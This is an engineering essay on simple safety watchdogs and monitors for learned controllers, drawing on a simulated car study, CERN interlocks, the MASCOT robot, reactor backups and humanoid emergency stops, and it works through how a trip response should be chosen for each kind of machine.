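Each controller drove 150 trips at four traffic levels with four random variations, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the same driving with the monitor on, and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Comparing the two runs showed which crashes the monitor prevented.

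C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when driving alone. The table gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
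| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

The monitor made every controller safer. C5 drove better than C2 but crashed more often once both had the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor and 18% more often when both did.

In default traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 of C2's 0.50 crashes per kilometre. Further training removed 0.21 crashes per kilometre, but the net reduction was entirely in crashes the monitor would have prevented anyway. The crashes it could not prevent were as frequent as before. Assuming that the monitor prevented the same share of crashes for C5 as for C2 would have underestimated C5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over the four traffic levels.

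The researchers give no error margins. Each traffic level had 600 trips, with at most one crash per trip, so chance could easily explain the 4% difference in default traffic. The drop in coverage appeared at all four levels and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

All five controllers came from one training process, so the experiment cannot show how often training has this effect. The car was also far from roadworthy, since even C5 crashed about every three kilometres in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists and do not claim that it is common in real vehicles.

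The monitor would probably perform worse in use than it did in the experiment. It could brake only immediately before a crash, so its false alarms had no consequences. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps, and the simulation ran at ten steps a second. At 0.6%, that is one false alarm every 17 seconds on average, although several in a row may have had the same cause. Nobody would accept a car that braked so often, so an operator would have to make the monitor less sensitive, which would probably reduce its coverage further.

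### What carries over to the warehouse robot

The same thing can happen to a watchdog that shuts down a moving robot. Suppose the controllers in a fleet break the speed limit 100 times a year and drive into something at a permitted speed ten times a year. A watchdog that measures only speed covers 100 of these 110 hazards, or 91%. If an update reduces the speed violations to ten, the watchdog's coverage falls to 50%, but the fleet still has ten collisions a year. If the update also makes the robots drive closer to shelves to save time, and collisions at permitted speeds rise to 12, the fleet is more dangerous than before, even though its controllers create only a fifth as many hazards.

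The checks before release should be less sensitive to training, because a welded contactor or a jammed brake has little to do with what the controller has learned. But training can still affect them. An updated controller might stop in different places, such as close to shelves that block part of the scanner's view. The area check would then miss more people, even though the scanner and the rule had not changed.

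Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This removes some of the saving expected from a simple watchdog. The operator could replay recorded trips with each new controller before installing it, but would also need staff to report collisions and near misses, since the watchdog cannot record hazards it did not detect.

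### A monitor that uses the controller's results

The simulated car's monitor had its own sensor and took no input from the controller. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a design that relaxes this separation to reduce needless stops.

It builds on an earlier system, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program detects obstacles in lidar data. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 10 cm, it would detect anything at least 30 cm tall at a distance of 10 m. Designers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

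In the newer design, the safety layer gets the lane boundaries from the learned layer. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the limit that the action would break, and the learned layer can propose another. The safety layer checks the new proposal and brakes if that is unsafe too.

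The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each configuration. They made the learned layer miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from a run on an empty road.

- When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned layer alone crashed every time. Both safety designs stopped the car every time.
- When the obstacle was beside the lane, nobody crashed. The learned layer alone finished every run, Perception Simplex finished one in ten, and the new design finished seven in ten.

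In a different simulator, the link to the learned layer let the car continue past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers never tested the two links together, because the learned model in the first simulator could not accept external limits.

The difference between one and seven completed runs is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety results are weaker, since ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%. The safety claim therefore depends on a proof, which allows the safety layer to use a learned function only if that function and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition, but a function that prepares data for the obstacle detector does not, because a fault in it could mislead both the detector and its monitor.

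The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection is the only function that fails. If lane detection fails too, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the safety layer may place an obstacle in the wrong lane. Suppose the lane fault has a 0.2 probability of causing an accident by itself, the missed obstacle has a 0.9 probability of causing one if nothing intervenes, and the wrong lane misleads the safety layer half the time. By the researchers' formulas, the accident probability is 0.92 without a safety layer, 0.20 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with the new design. The researchers call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on these probabilities.

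The researchers also assumed correct lane detection in every experiment, so they never tested the case in which the link adds risk. Both results came from the same learned model, and camera glare could corrupt both at once even if neither depends on the other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs also failed together.

For the warehouse robot, the link from the watchdog to the controller is worth having, but the link from the controller to the watchdog resembles Koopman's command override. A car may be unusable without that second link, but a robot on a level floor loses only time when it stops. If the robot's watchdog needed to know where the aisles are, a sensor reading magnetic strips in the floor would be a safer source than the controller.

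### Failures that a monitor leaves to the controller

Engineers can also look for a monitor's gaps through analysis. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simple monitor that checks a learned program for estimating how much charge is left in a car battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, which can make the battery overheat uncontrollably. The monitor watches voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before that happens.

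The researchers took the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, and assigned the measures against them to either the monitor or the learned program. They gave the learned program several of these measures, including detecting a value that is stuck within the valid range. A range check cannot detect this, because a charge reading of 60% looks the same whether it is correct or has been stuck for an hour.

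Skoglund and colleagues conclude from the pattern that, in general, the monitor must be able to intervene whenever the complex part fails, whatever the failure. Otherwise, the complex part must still meet some of the safety requirements itself. If the warehouse robot's watchdog measures only speed, the operator therefore needs safety evidence that the learned controller will avoid the occupied ladder.

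### A mistake in a 321-state design

A small design should make mistakes easier to find, and a robot used in fusion research offers a test of this. Engineers at Culham in England use the robot, MASCOT, to repair the inside of the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. An operator moves one pair of mechanical arms, and a second pair in the reactor copies the movement. The planned version, MASCOT 6, would also be able to do some repetitive tasks by itself. The arms at the operator's end would then copy the robot's movements and could hit the operator.

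The safety design therefore has two speed limits, and the limit for autonomous movement is half the limit for manual control. A foot pedal switches between the two modes. One component tracks the mode, and another checks the speed and stops the arms if they exceed the limit.

In *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, Luckcuck (2021) translated six of the design's seven components into a formal language for processes that run at the same time, leaving out one that only signals that the control system is active. The model has 321 states and 804 transitions, and a checking program can search all of them.

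The search revealed a mistake in the order of events. When the speed component detected that the arms were moving too fast in autonomous mode, the operator could press the pedal before the component put the system into its safe state. The mode component would then start changing to the higher limit, and the two components would get stuck waiting for each other. The MASCOT team confirmed the mistake, and Luckcuck changed the model so that the speed check always came first.

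The design team had described each component sensibly but made a mistake in how two of them interacted. The warehouse watchdog's release logic has a similar gap. A person may step into the scanner's field just as the supervisor presses the approval button, and the list of transitions does not specify which event comes first. The designers need to add a rule that a trip always takes priority.

The case study shows that formal modelling can find a real mistake in a small safety system, but the model was simpler than the machine, with one speed measurement in place of several joints on each arm. Luckcuck had to assume that the system could be in only one mode at a time, because the design document did not make this clear. Nobody had built the safety system yet, so he tested his monitoring tool on invented event records based on MASCOT's logs. The tool checked a complete record of 193 events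 in 0.15 seconds, but took 6.8 seconds when it received the events one by one, because it rechecked all the events so far each time. That made it too slow to supervise a moving robot, even with a small model.

### Program size and the chance of having no faults

A short program has fewer places for faults, but not necessarily fewer faults per line. Sha's argument about complexity and budget does not require a lower rate. If a 500-line watchdog and a 100,000-line controller both have one remaining fault per thousand lines, the watchdog has half a fault on average and the controller has 100. If the watchdog had ten times as many faults per line, it would still average only five.

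The claim that a watchdog has no design faults at all requires a much lower fault rate. If faults occur at random, a 500-line program with an average of half a fault has a 61% chance of having none. A 99% chance, the figure in the Sizewell-style calculation, requires an average of 0.01, or one fault in 50,000 lines. Shortening the program to 250 lines would only double the permitted number of faults per line. A watchdog's small size helps mainly because it makes proofs and exhaustive checks possible.

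### Interlocks at the Large Hadron Collider

A much larger system with a similar release rule has operating records. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, circulates proton beams powerful enough to damage the machine. According to *The CERN Beam Interlock System*, by Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, about 20 subsystems report their status to a central interlock. Beam can enter the collider only if these subsystems are in the correct state. If one fails later, the interlock triggers a separate system that removes the beam.

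CERN handles simple and complicated interlock conditions in separate systems. Ponce, Wenninger and colleagues describe the core interlock as built entirely in hardware. Since 2008, a separate software system has handled complicated conditions that involve several parts of the collider or that engineers need to add quickly. Todd's slides on the hardware interlock list reasons for confidence in it, including a separate critical function with fewer critical circuits, an analysis of how parts can fail, and mature electronics.

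The best data concern the LHC's beam dumping system, which removes the beam from the collider. In *Reliability Analysis of the LHC Beam Dumping System*, Filippini counted 139 failure events from 2010 to 2012, with the annual count falling from 58 to 33. None was a critical safety failure, and no such failure occurred in the rest of the collider's first operating period. Filippini, Carlier and colleagues report in the accompanying paper that some internal failures made the system remove the beam safely, the equivalent of a needless trip.

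This is a good record, but it is too short to confirm the designers' estimate that the system met SIL 4, which means fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The first operating period lasted from 2009 to 2013, and even four years of uninterrupted operation would be only about 35,000 hours. If there were no failures in that time, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is almost ten thousand times higher than the SIL 4 limit.

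It is also hard to credit the record to simplicity, because the system needs redundancy and constant monitoring. It is meant never to operate in a condition where one more fault could defeat it. *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (Dehning, 2016) explains that greater reliability often requires a more complex system, but complexity reduces the time the machine is available. Arguments for simplicity tend to omit this conflict. CERN's engineers had to compromise between reliability and availability.

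An interlock's clean record also covers only the hazards it was built for. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault during tests caused an arc that damaged the collider and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) reports in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium flow far exceeded the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. The engineers then revised the analysis and the protection.

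CERN plans to replace the interlock during a long shutdown, and *Reliability analysis of the new beam Interlock system for CERN's accelerator complex* (2025) describes a successor with the same architecture. The engineers' decision to keep that design after years of use is a good sign, but they had no second collider with a different interlock to compare it with.

### A reactor backup without a computer

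The French companies EDF and AREVA claimed that two computer-based safety systems in their EPR reactor would together fail on only one demand in a billion. British nuclear regulators doubted this when they assessed the design, and suggested a hardware backup as one possible solution.

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the designers' two main changes were to lower the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and to add a Non-Computerised Safety System. The regulator also lists one-way communication from the main protection system to less important systems, which keeps faults in those systems from spreading to the main one.

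The backup did not replace the computers. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* states that the backup's technical platform must also meet nuclear safety standards, so its designers still have to demonstrate its quality. EDF Energy places the backup in safety class 2 and the computerised protection system in class 1, the highest.

The regulators' decision is evidence from expert judgement rather than from a comparison of failure rates. It supports using a simple device as a second, different channel, as at Sizewell B, but gives much less support to using one alone.

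### A checklist of doubts

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. A report by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) for the British defence laboratory Dstl collects defeaters for monitors of learned components, drawn partly from workshops with specialists. The table applies eight of them to the warehouse robot.

| Reason for doubt | How it could affect the watchdog | Possible answer |
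|---|---|---|
| The finished device differs from its design | A translation program changes the order of two instructions | Test the device itself with deliberate faults |
| Checks sometimes take too long | A worn contactor opens in 120 ms instead of 50 ms | Time it at every shift test and set a limit |
| The monitor and the monitored part fail for the same reason | Dust blinds both laser scanners | Add a bumper that detects contact |
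| The machine leaves its intended conditions unnoticed | Staff move the robot to a hall with a ramp | Add a tilt sensor that prevents release |
| The monitor is too strict or too lax | Frequent trips lead staff to bypass it | Analyse the whole warehouse, including the staff |
| The tests do not resemble real use | The test dummy stands, but staff often kneel | Have someone outside the design team review the tests |
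| The monitor goes out of date | A new controller creates different hazards | Repeat the joint tests after each update |
| Nobody has planned the role of people | A night worker has no second person to call | Rehearse releases on every shift |

Bloomfield and colleagues cover changes over time in a separate part of their report and leave the role of people outside its scope, but both are central to this watchdog.

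Some of their remedies also conflict. They suggest simplifying a monitor that responds too slowly and improving one that misses hazards, but an improvement may need more sensors and calculation. Restricting the machine's use often resolves the conflict. For example, the operator could ban ladders from aisles while robots are driving.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a simple watchdog with a redundant architecture on the same machine and for the same money. The simulated car had one monitor or none, MASCOT's designers had one safety system, and the LHC has both simple and redundant parts. A useful trial would give three designs the same robot, list of hazards and budget:

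- one simple watchdog
- two simple watchdogs with different sensors and processors
- a duplicated controller that stops the robot when the two copies disagree

Several teams would have to build each design, because otherwise one unusually good team could decide the result.

The trial should first test whether simplicity makes safety easier to demonstrate. Someone outside the teams would hide faults in some of the finished designs, such as a wrong timer setting or a missing trip condition. Assessors who did not know which designs had faults would get 200 hours to examine each design. They would report the faults they found and estimate the probability that any remained. Simplicity would have helped if they found more of the simple watchdog's faults and their estimates were accurate, but if they were only more confident about that design, its simplicity would have given them false confidence.

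A second part would measure protection. The researchers would have to create hazards deliberately, first in simulation and then with dummies in a closed hall, because waiting for real accidents would take too long. Even the single-channel watchdog in the earlier calculation misses only one trip every 2.3 years in a fleet of 100 robots. If one design missed 10% of the hazards and another missed 5%, the researchers would need about 435 hazards per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should repeat the tests with controllers from several training runs to find out how often better training reduces a monitor's coverage.

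Human approval would be the hardest part to test. The researchers could place a dummy hand under a stopped robot and record whether the supervisor approved the release, while a hidden second switch kept the motors off. These tests would have to be as rare as real faults, because supervisors who expected one every day would look more carefully than usual. Ten fleets running ten tests each would supply 100 tests a year. If supervisors wrongly approved eight of them, the true rate of wrongful approval could be from about 3.5% to 15%.

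## When is cutting power itself dangerous?

A trip makes the warehouse robot safe only because springs close its brakes and its floor is level. Some other machines need power to hold something up, keep their balance or get out of the way, so a trip can cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

### Five machines without power

The weights, speeds and heights in the table are invented but realistic.

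| Machine | First seconds without actuator power | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s | Stops after about a metre | The spring-applied brakes |
| Arm holding a 20 kg box 1.5 m up | Sags until its brakes close, and may drop the box | The joint brakes and the grip |
| Walking humanoid, 80 kg | Falls over in about a second | Legs, motor drives, balance sensors and a processor |
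| Car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Rolls almost 90 m in three seconds with nothing steering it | Steering, brakes and some view of the traffic |
| Drone, 2 kg, 30 m up | Hits the ground after 2.5 seconds at 24 m/s | Enough rotors, and the electronics that balance them |

Good mechanical design can make the arm safe without power. Standard Bots' *Safety* describes a category 1 emergency stop for a robot arm, in which the brakes engage after the power is cut. If the brakes take a tenth of a second to close, a freely falling arm drops 5 cm, enough to crush a finger. Closing the brakes before cutting the power avoids this. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop that leaves the motors on so that the joints don't sag, but, like a category 2 stop, it cannot serve as a trip. If a motor or compressed air holds the gripper's jaws shut, cutting power may drop the box,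 which would land at 5.4 m/s. Jaws closed by a spring keep their grip without power.

### A robot that has to balance

Brakes cannot keep a walking robot upright. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 80 kg falls like a stiff pole. If it is leaning by 5 degrees when its joints lock, it reaches the floor about 1.2 seconds later. Its head lands at 7 m/s, and the fall releases about 670 joules, 1.5 times the warehouse robot's kinetic energy at top speed. Someone standing within 1.7 m who needs half a second to react has time to walk only one metre.

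If the joints go limp instead, the robot falls sooner but folds up closer to its own feet. The German company Neura Robotics takes a similar approach with its 80 kg humanoid. According to a July 2026 article carried by Mint, its founder said the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Makers of humanoids said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt by one, but this is weak evidence of safety because the robots are only starting to enter workplaces.

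Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of Digit, its two-legged robot for factories and warehouses. By the third generation, Digit's only safety-rated protection was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the controller failed, Digit fell over, which created risks the company had not accounted for.

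Agility next added an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Its safety functions are PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This stop also applies when communication fails.

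The external controller's failure shows why the heartbeat rule doesn't transfer directly from wheeled robots to legged ones. On the warehouse robot, a lost signal should cut the power, because a needless trip only wastes time. If a fleet of humanoids had 5,000 false trips a year, as in the earlier example, and lost power each time, the robots would fall needlessly 5,000 times a year.

In its account, Agility doesn't say which software keeps Digit upright during a controlled stop. If the main control system does, the safety controller can order the stop but depends on the software it is meant to guard against to keep Digit upright. PL d would then describe how reliably Digit receives the order and loses power afterwards, but would provide little information about whether it stays upright in between.

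Besides the stop, Agility uses physical barriers around every Digit it has deployed, so a fall is unlikely to hit anyone. The company wants the fifth-generation Digit to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people.

### A standard in draft

Such robots do not yet have their own international safety standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively balance, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry.

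ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, members were still reviewing a committee draft. The expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to Mint.

The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid in a shop or home. It also excludes flying robots and road vehicles. A planned second part will cover fitting the robots into particular workplaces. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility among the leaders of the US delegation. They have the most experience of how these machines fall, but they also have an interest in rules that their companies' products can meet.

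### Cutting power after a delay

The timed version of the category 1 stop is the smallest change to a simple power cut. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, a page from a motion-control equipment maker, suggests a separate timer for longer delays. The stop signal also goes straight to the drive, which can react while the timer runs.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a more elaborate software stop for Spot, its four-legged robot. A computer outside the robot must keep answering challenges. Each challenge is a number, and the correct answer is the same number with every binary digit flipped. If no correct answer arrives before a first timeout, Spot tries to sit down and then cuts its motor power. After a second timeout, it loses power whatever state it is in. The second timeout typically comes three to four seconds after the first (Boston Dynamics, 2022).

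Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that abruptly cutting power makes the Spot robot drop. *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) lists its weight as 32.7 kg, its walking height as 61 cm and its sitting height as 19 cm. From walking height, the body would fall about 42 cm in 0.3 seconds and release up to 135 joules. Having the robot sit before power is cut avoids most of this fall.

The delay may leave a faulty controller with power for up to four seconds. In that time, it could drive Spot 6.4 m at the robot's top speed of 1.6 m/s. This risk is reasonable when the trip comes from a lost radio link, since the controller is probably working properly, but much less so when a joint has just exceeded its speed limit. A watchdog could keep the delay for a lost link and shorten or remove it for a joint moving too fast.

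### A small routine that sits the robot down

Designers can give the watchdog its own routine for sitting or kneeling, so that it doesn't depend on the controller. This routine is the safe controller of the Simplex architecture, with only one manoeuvre. It needs joint angles, body tilt and working motors, but no map, camera or learned model.

Engineers could prove parts of such a routine correct and test it from thousands of postures, but they could not check every case, because joint angles and floor conditions vary continuously. A routine that works on a level floor may fail on stairs, so the robot would need to stay off stairs or have a separate routine for them.

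The routine also needs power, which the battery may no longer supply. Spot's 564 watt-hour battery lasts about 90 minutes, so the robot uses roughly 380 watts on average. Four seconds at that rate uses 0.4 watt-hours, less than a thousandth of the battery's capacity. Even if peak power is much higher, a small reserve supply should be enough for the robot to sit down.

An even simpler fallback needs no planned movement. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes a four-legged robot whose emergency-stop button puts the joints into "high damping", where they resist being moved but no longer accept commands. The robot may then settle to the floor. A motor can produce this resistance without a battery if a switch short-circuits its windings. The method suits four-legged robots better than two-legged ones, because a humanoid with stiff joints topples.

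### Exit states for interrupted work

A robot can lose permission to continue even when nothing is broken, for example because its supervisor ends a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, and points out that stopping an action halfway can create risks of its own. Each task therefore needs approved exit states, which are the conditions the robot is allowed to end up in after it loses authorization.

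Suppose a humanoid robot is lifting a box onto a shelf. If the box is still at waist height, the robot could lower it to the floor. If the box is already halfway onto the shelf, letting go might drop it on someone, so it is better to push it the rest of the way. In either case, the robot then steps back and sits down.

Existing systems may already contain some of these exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they lose power, and the standards PackML and ISA-88, which standardise the operating states of packaging machines and batch processes. He advises checking that these exits cover the robot's tasks, withdrawing authorization at random points, and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan.

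Random tests can miss a short dangerous moment. If the box is in an awkward position for 0.2 seconds of a one-minute task, there is a 37% chance that 300 random tests will all miss it. Engineers should add tests at the moments when the task changes, such as when the box first touches the shelf.

The right exit also depends on how far the task has progressed. If the watchdog can get this information only from the controller, a wrong report could select the wrong exit. An unconditional power cut after a fixed time, as on Spot, limits the damage.

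### How much more must people trust?

Suppose 100 humanoids have the same trip rates as the earlier fleet, with 100 real faults and 5,000 false trips a year. Assume the controller fails to sit the robot down in every real fault and in 1% of false trips, while a separate sit-down routine fails in 1% of all trips.

| Response to a trip | What people must trust besides the watchdog | Falls a year |
|---|---|---|
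| Immediate cut | That nobody is within reach of a fall | 5,100 |
| Delayed cut | The timer, and the controller, drives and battery during the delay | 150 |
| Separate sitting routine | Its code, processor and sensors, the drives and a power reserve | 51 |
| Exit states | Whatever carries out the exit, the approved plan and the report of the task's progress | Depends on what carries out the exit |

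If someone is within reach in one of every hundred falls, falling robots would hit 51 people a year with the immediate cut, one or two a year with the delayed cut, and one every two years with the sitting routine. The inputs are all guesses, and the calculation leaves out anyone the robot strikes during the delay. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers because false trips are much more common than real faults. But even the lowest figure is too high for a robot that could crush someone, which supports Agility's decision to keep its barriers for now.

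### Machines that have to keep going

A car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind. If it brakes from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², it stops after five seconds and 75 m, and then stands in its lane. A driver following at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, has to see the stationary car from at least 120 m away to avoid hitting it. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018), Törngren, Zhang and colleagues name the left lane of a motorway and a tunnel as places where simply stopping could be very risky.

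One proposal is a supervisor that is simpler than the main driving system but can still bring the car to the roadside. It would have its own sensors, a simplified model of the surroundings, and a planner that runs continuously so that it can take over at once. Another component would monitor the main system for errors and trigger the switch. If the supervisor failed, the main system would detect the loss of the supervisor's signal and bring the car to safety. Slowing gently from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 m, and the steering, brakes and sensors have to work throughout.

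Törngren and colleagues doubt that duplicating the main system would work as well as their supervisor. Designers would still have to show that either copy was safe, and deal with the usual problems of common-cause failures and disagreements between channels. But their supervisor is much more complex than a simple watchdog. They accept that it could not make up for every limitation of the main system, and that more cautious perception could cause new hazards through false alarms. They had not built or tested the design when they published it.

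A drone has even fewer options. Descending from 30 m at 2 m/s takes 15 seconds, and throughout that time enough rotors, a power supply and the balancing electronics must keep working despite any single fault. Voting among three channels is one way to keep the electronics working. A parachute is the closest equivalent to a spring-applied brake, but it needs some height to open and does not control where the drone lands.

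The watchdog is still useful on both machines while they are parked. It can control the release, then hand over to a system that must not lose power on the way.

### A larger safety computer

NVIDIA, the chip designer, is moving away from small, separate safety devices. Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the company introduced Halos for Robotics, a computer and software system that runs a robot's AI alongside its safety functions. Amit Goel, a senior director at NVIDIA, said the system can interpret sensor data about hazards, stop the robot when conditions are unsafe and let it continue when they are safe. Mint quotes him as saying that the safety and functional "brains" "need to talk to each other often and with much higher context".

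NVIDIA says its computer module has a physically isolated "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, suitable for functions up to SIL 3. The company counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms across the chip. Isolated virtual machines can keep the safety software separate from the AI, and cameras around the worksite can show what the robot's own sensors miss. NVIDIA also says outside assessors have confirmed its compliance with the relevant standards.

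These are the maker's claims, and most concern the computer. The 22,000 mechanisms help find faults in the chip, but their number does not measure how often the software would overlook a kneeling worker. Using a component suitable for SIL 3 does not make the finished robot SIL 3. NVIDIA requires a non-disclosure agreement for access to its application note on using the system for safety, so outsiders cannot examine that part of the argument.

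A small watchdog cannot recognise people, which is the best reason for the added complexity. A humanoid working without barriers has to detect people, and Agility plans to use NVIDIA's computer for this in its next Digit. Fewer needless stops would also make falls less likely.

To justify the system, its makers would need to compare its coverage and false stops with those of a simple watchdog that uses a controlled stop, on the same robot and against the same hazards. The tests should include glare, dust and partly hidden people. Showing from use alone, with 95% confidence, that people-detection fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need six years, and an update to the learned software could restart the count.

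The exchange between the controller and the safety software needs its own tests. Engineers could feed the safety software false information from the controller and check that it never relaxes a limit. If it does, the system has the same weakness as Koopman's command override. A separate small watchdog underneath, with its own sensors and a delayed power cut, would limit what engineers have to prove about the large computer. A list of mechanisms is not yet the "solid safety argument backed by data" that Agility Robotics, in US Senate testimony, said the industry owes the public.

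### When the power comes back

On the warehouse robot, releasing actuator power and starting motion are separate events. On a balancing robot they can coincide, because standing still takes constant small movements. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* warns that a powered Spot may flail its legs while someone handles it, as it tries to control its balance. Checking that the controller is commanding no movement is therefore not enough.

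The robot's posture may also have changed. Suppose a humanoid has fallen with one knee bent at a right angle, but its controller still has the standing posture in memory. If power returns and the knee straightens at three radians per second, the foot on a 40 cm lower leg moves through a 63 cm arc in about half a second. The drives should first hold the joints where they are, with little force, and the robot should get up only after a separate command. Spot separates at least the first steps, because its "no stop" setting allows the motors to power on but does not turn them on.

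Under Rainbow Robotics' recovery instructions, the operator releases the emergency-stop button, restores the robot's posture, and then finds and fixes the problem before using the robot again. Standing up takes motor power, so the joints may move before anyone knows what went wrong. It would be safer to look for the cause while the robot lies on the floor, and to use a slow recovery mode if it has to move for the inspection.

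Compressed air, stretched springs and raised parts still hold energy after actuator power is removed. Rainbow warns that its robot's legs do not lock after power-off, so it may still slide, roll or fall on a slope or stairs. Anyone inspecting it should approach from the side it cannot fall towards.

The hardest case is a person trapped under or inside the machine. In 1981, a robotic arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), he had climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the robot. Opening the fence would have disconnected the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know that and could not help him until someone shut it down.

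If a robot arm has trapped someone, cutting power removes the motor's force, but spring-applied brakes then hold the arm against the person. Restoring power to back the arm away would mean relying on the controller that had just failed. Each braked joint therefore needs a manual release, and staff should practise using it. Someone must support a raised arm before its brake is released, because the arm will drop. Joints that go limp without power are easier to move, but Boston Dynamics warns that they can still pinch fingers.

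### A rule for choosing

Designers can choose the response to a trip in three steps:

1. Take the worst place, posture and load in which a trip could happen, and assume that all actuator power disappears at once. If this would not seriously endanger anyone who might be there, cut the power immediately.
2. Otherwise, look for a state that passes the first step and that the machine can reach within seconds. If people can tolerate an occasional failure on the way, use a controlled stop, preferably run by something simpler than the controller, and cut the power when the time is up.
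3. If even a rare failure on the way could kill someone, the machine needs redundancy that keeps it running until it reaches such a state.

The warehouse robot passes the first step on a level floor, and the arm passes if its brakes and jaws hold without power. A humanoid passes inside a closed workcell. Near people, a small robot like Spot may need only the second step, but an 80 kg humanoid probably needs the third. A car in traffic and a drone above people certainly need the third, though both pass the first step once they are parked.

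Changing the machine's design may be cheaper than adding redundancy. The US company Dexmate puts its robot's long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, and its co-founder told the same reporter that keeping the weight low down stops the robot from falling. If that is also true when the arms are stretched out and loaded, and the arms have suitable brakes, simply cutting power is enough again.
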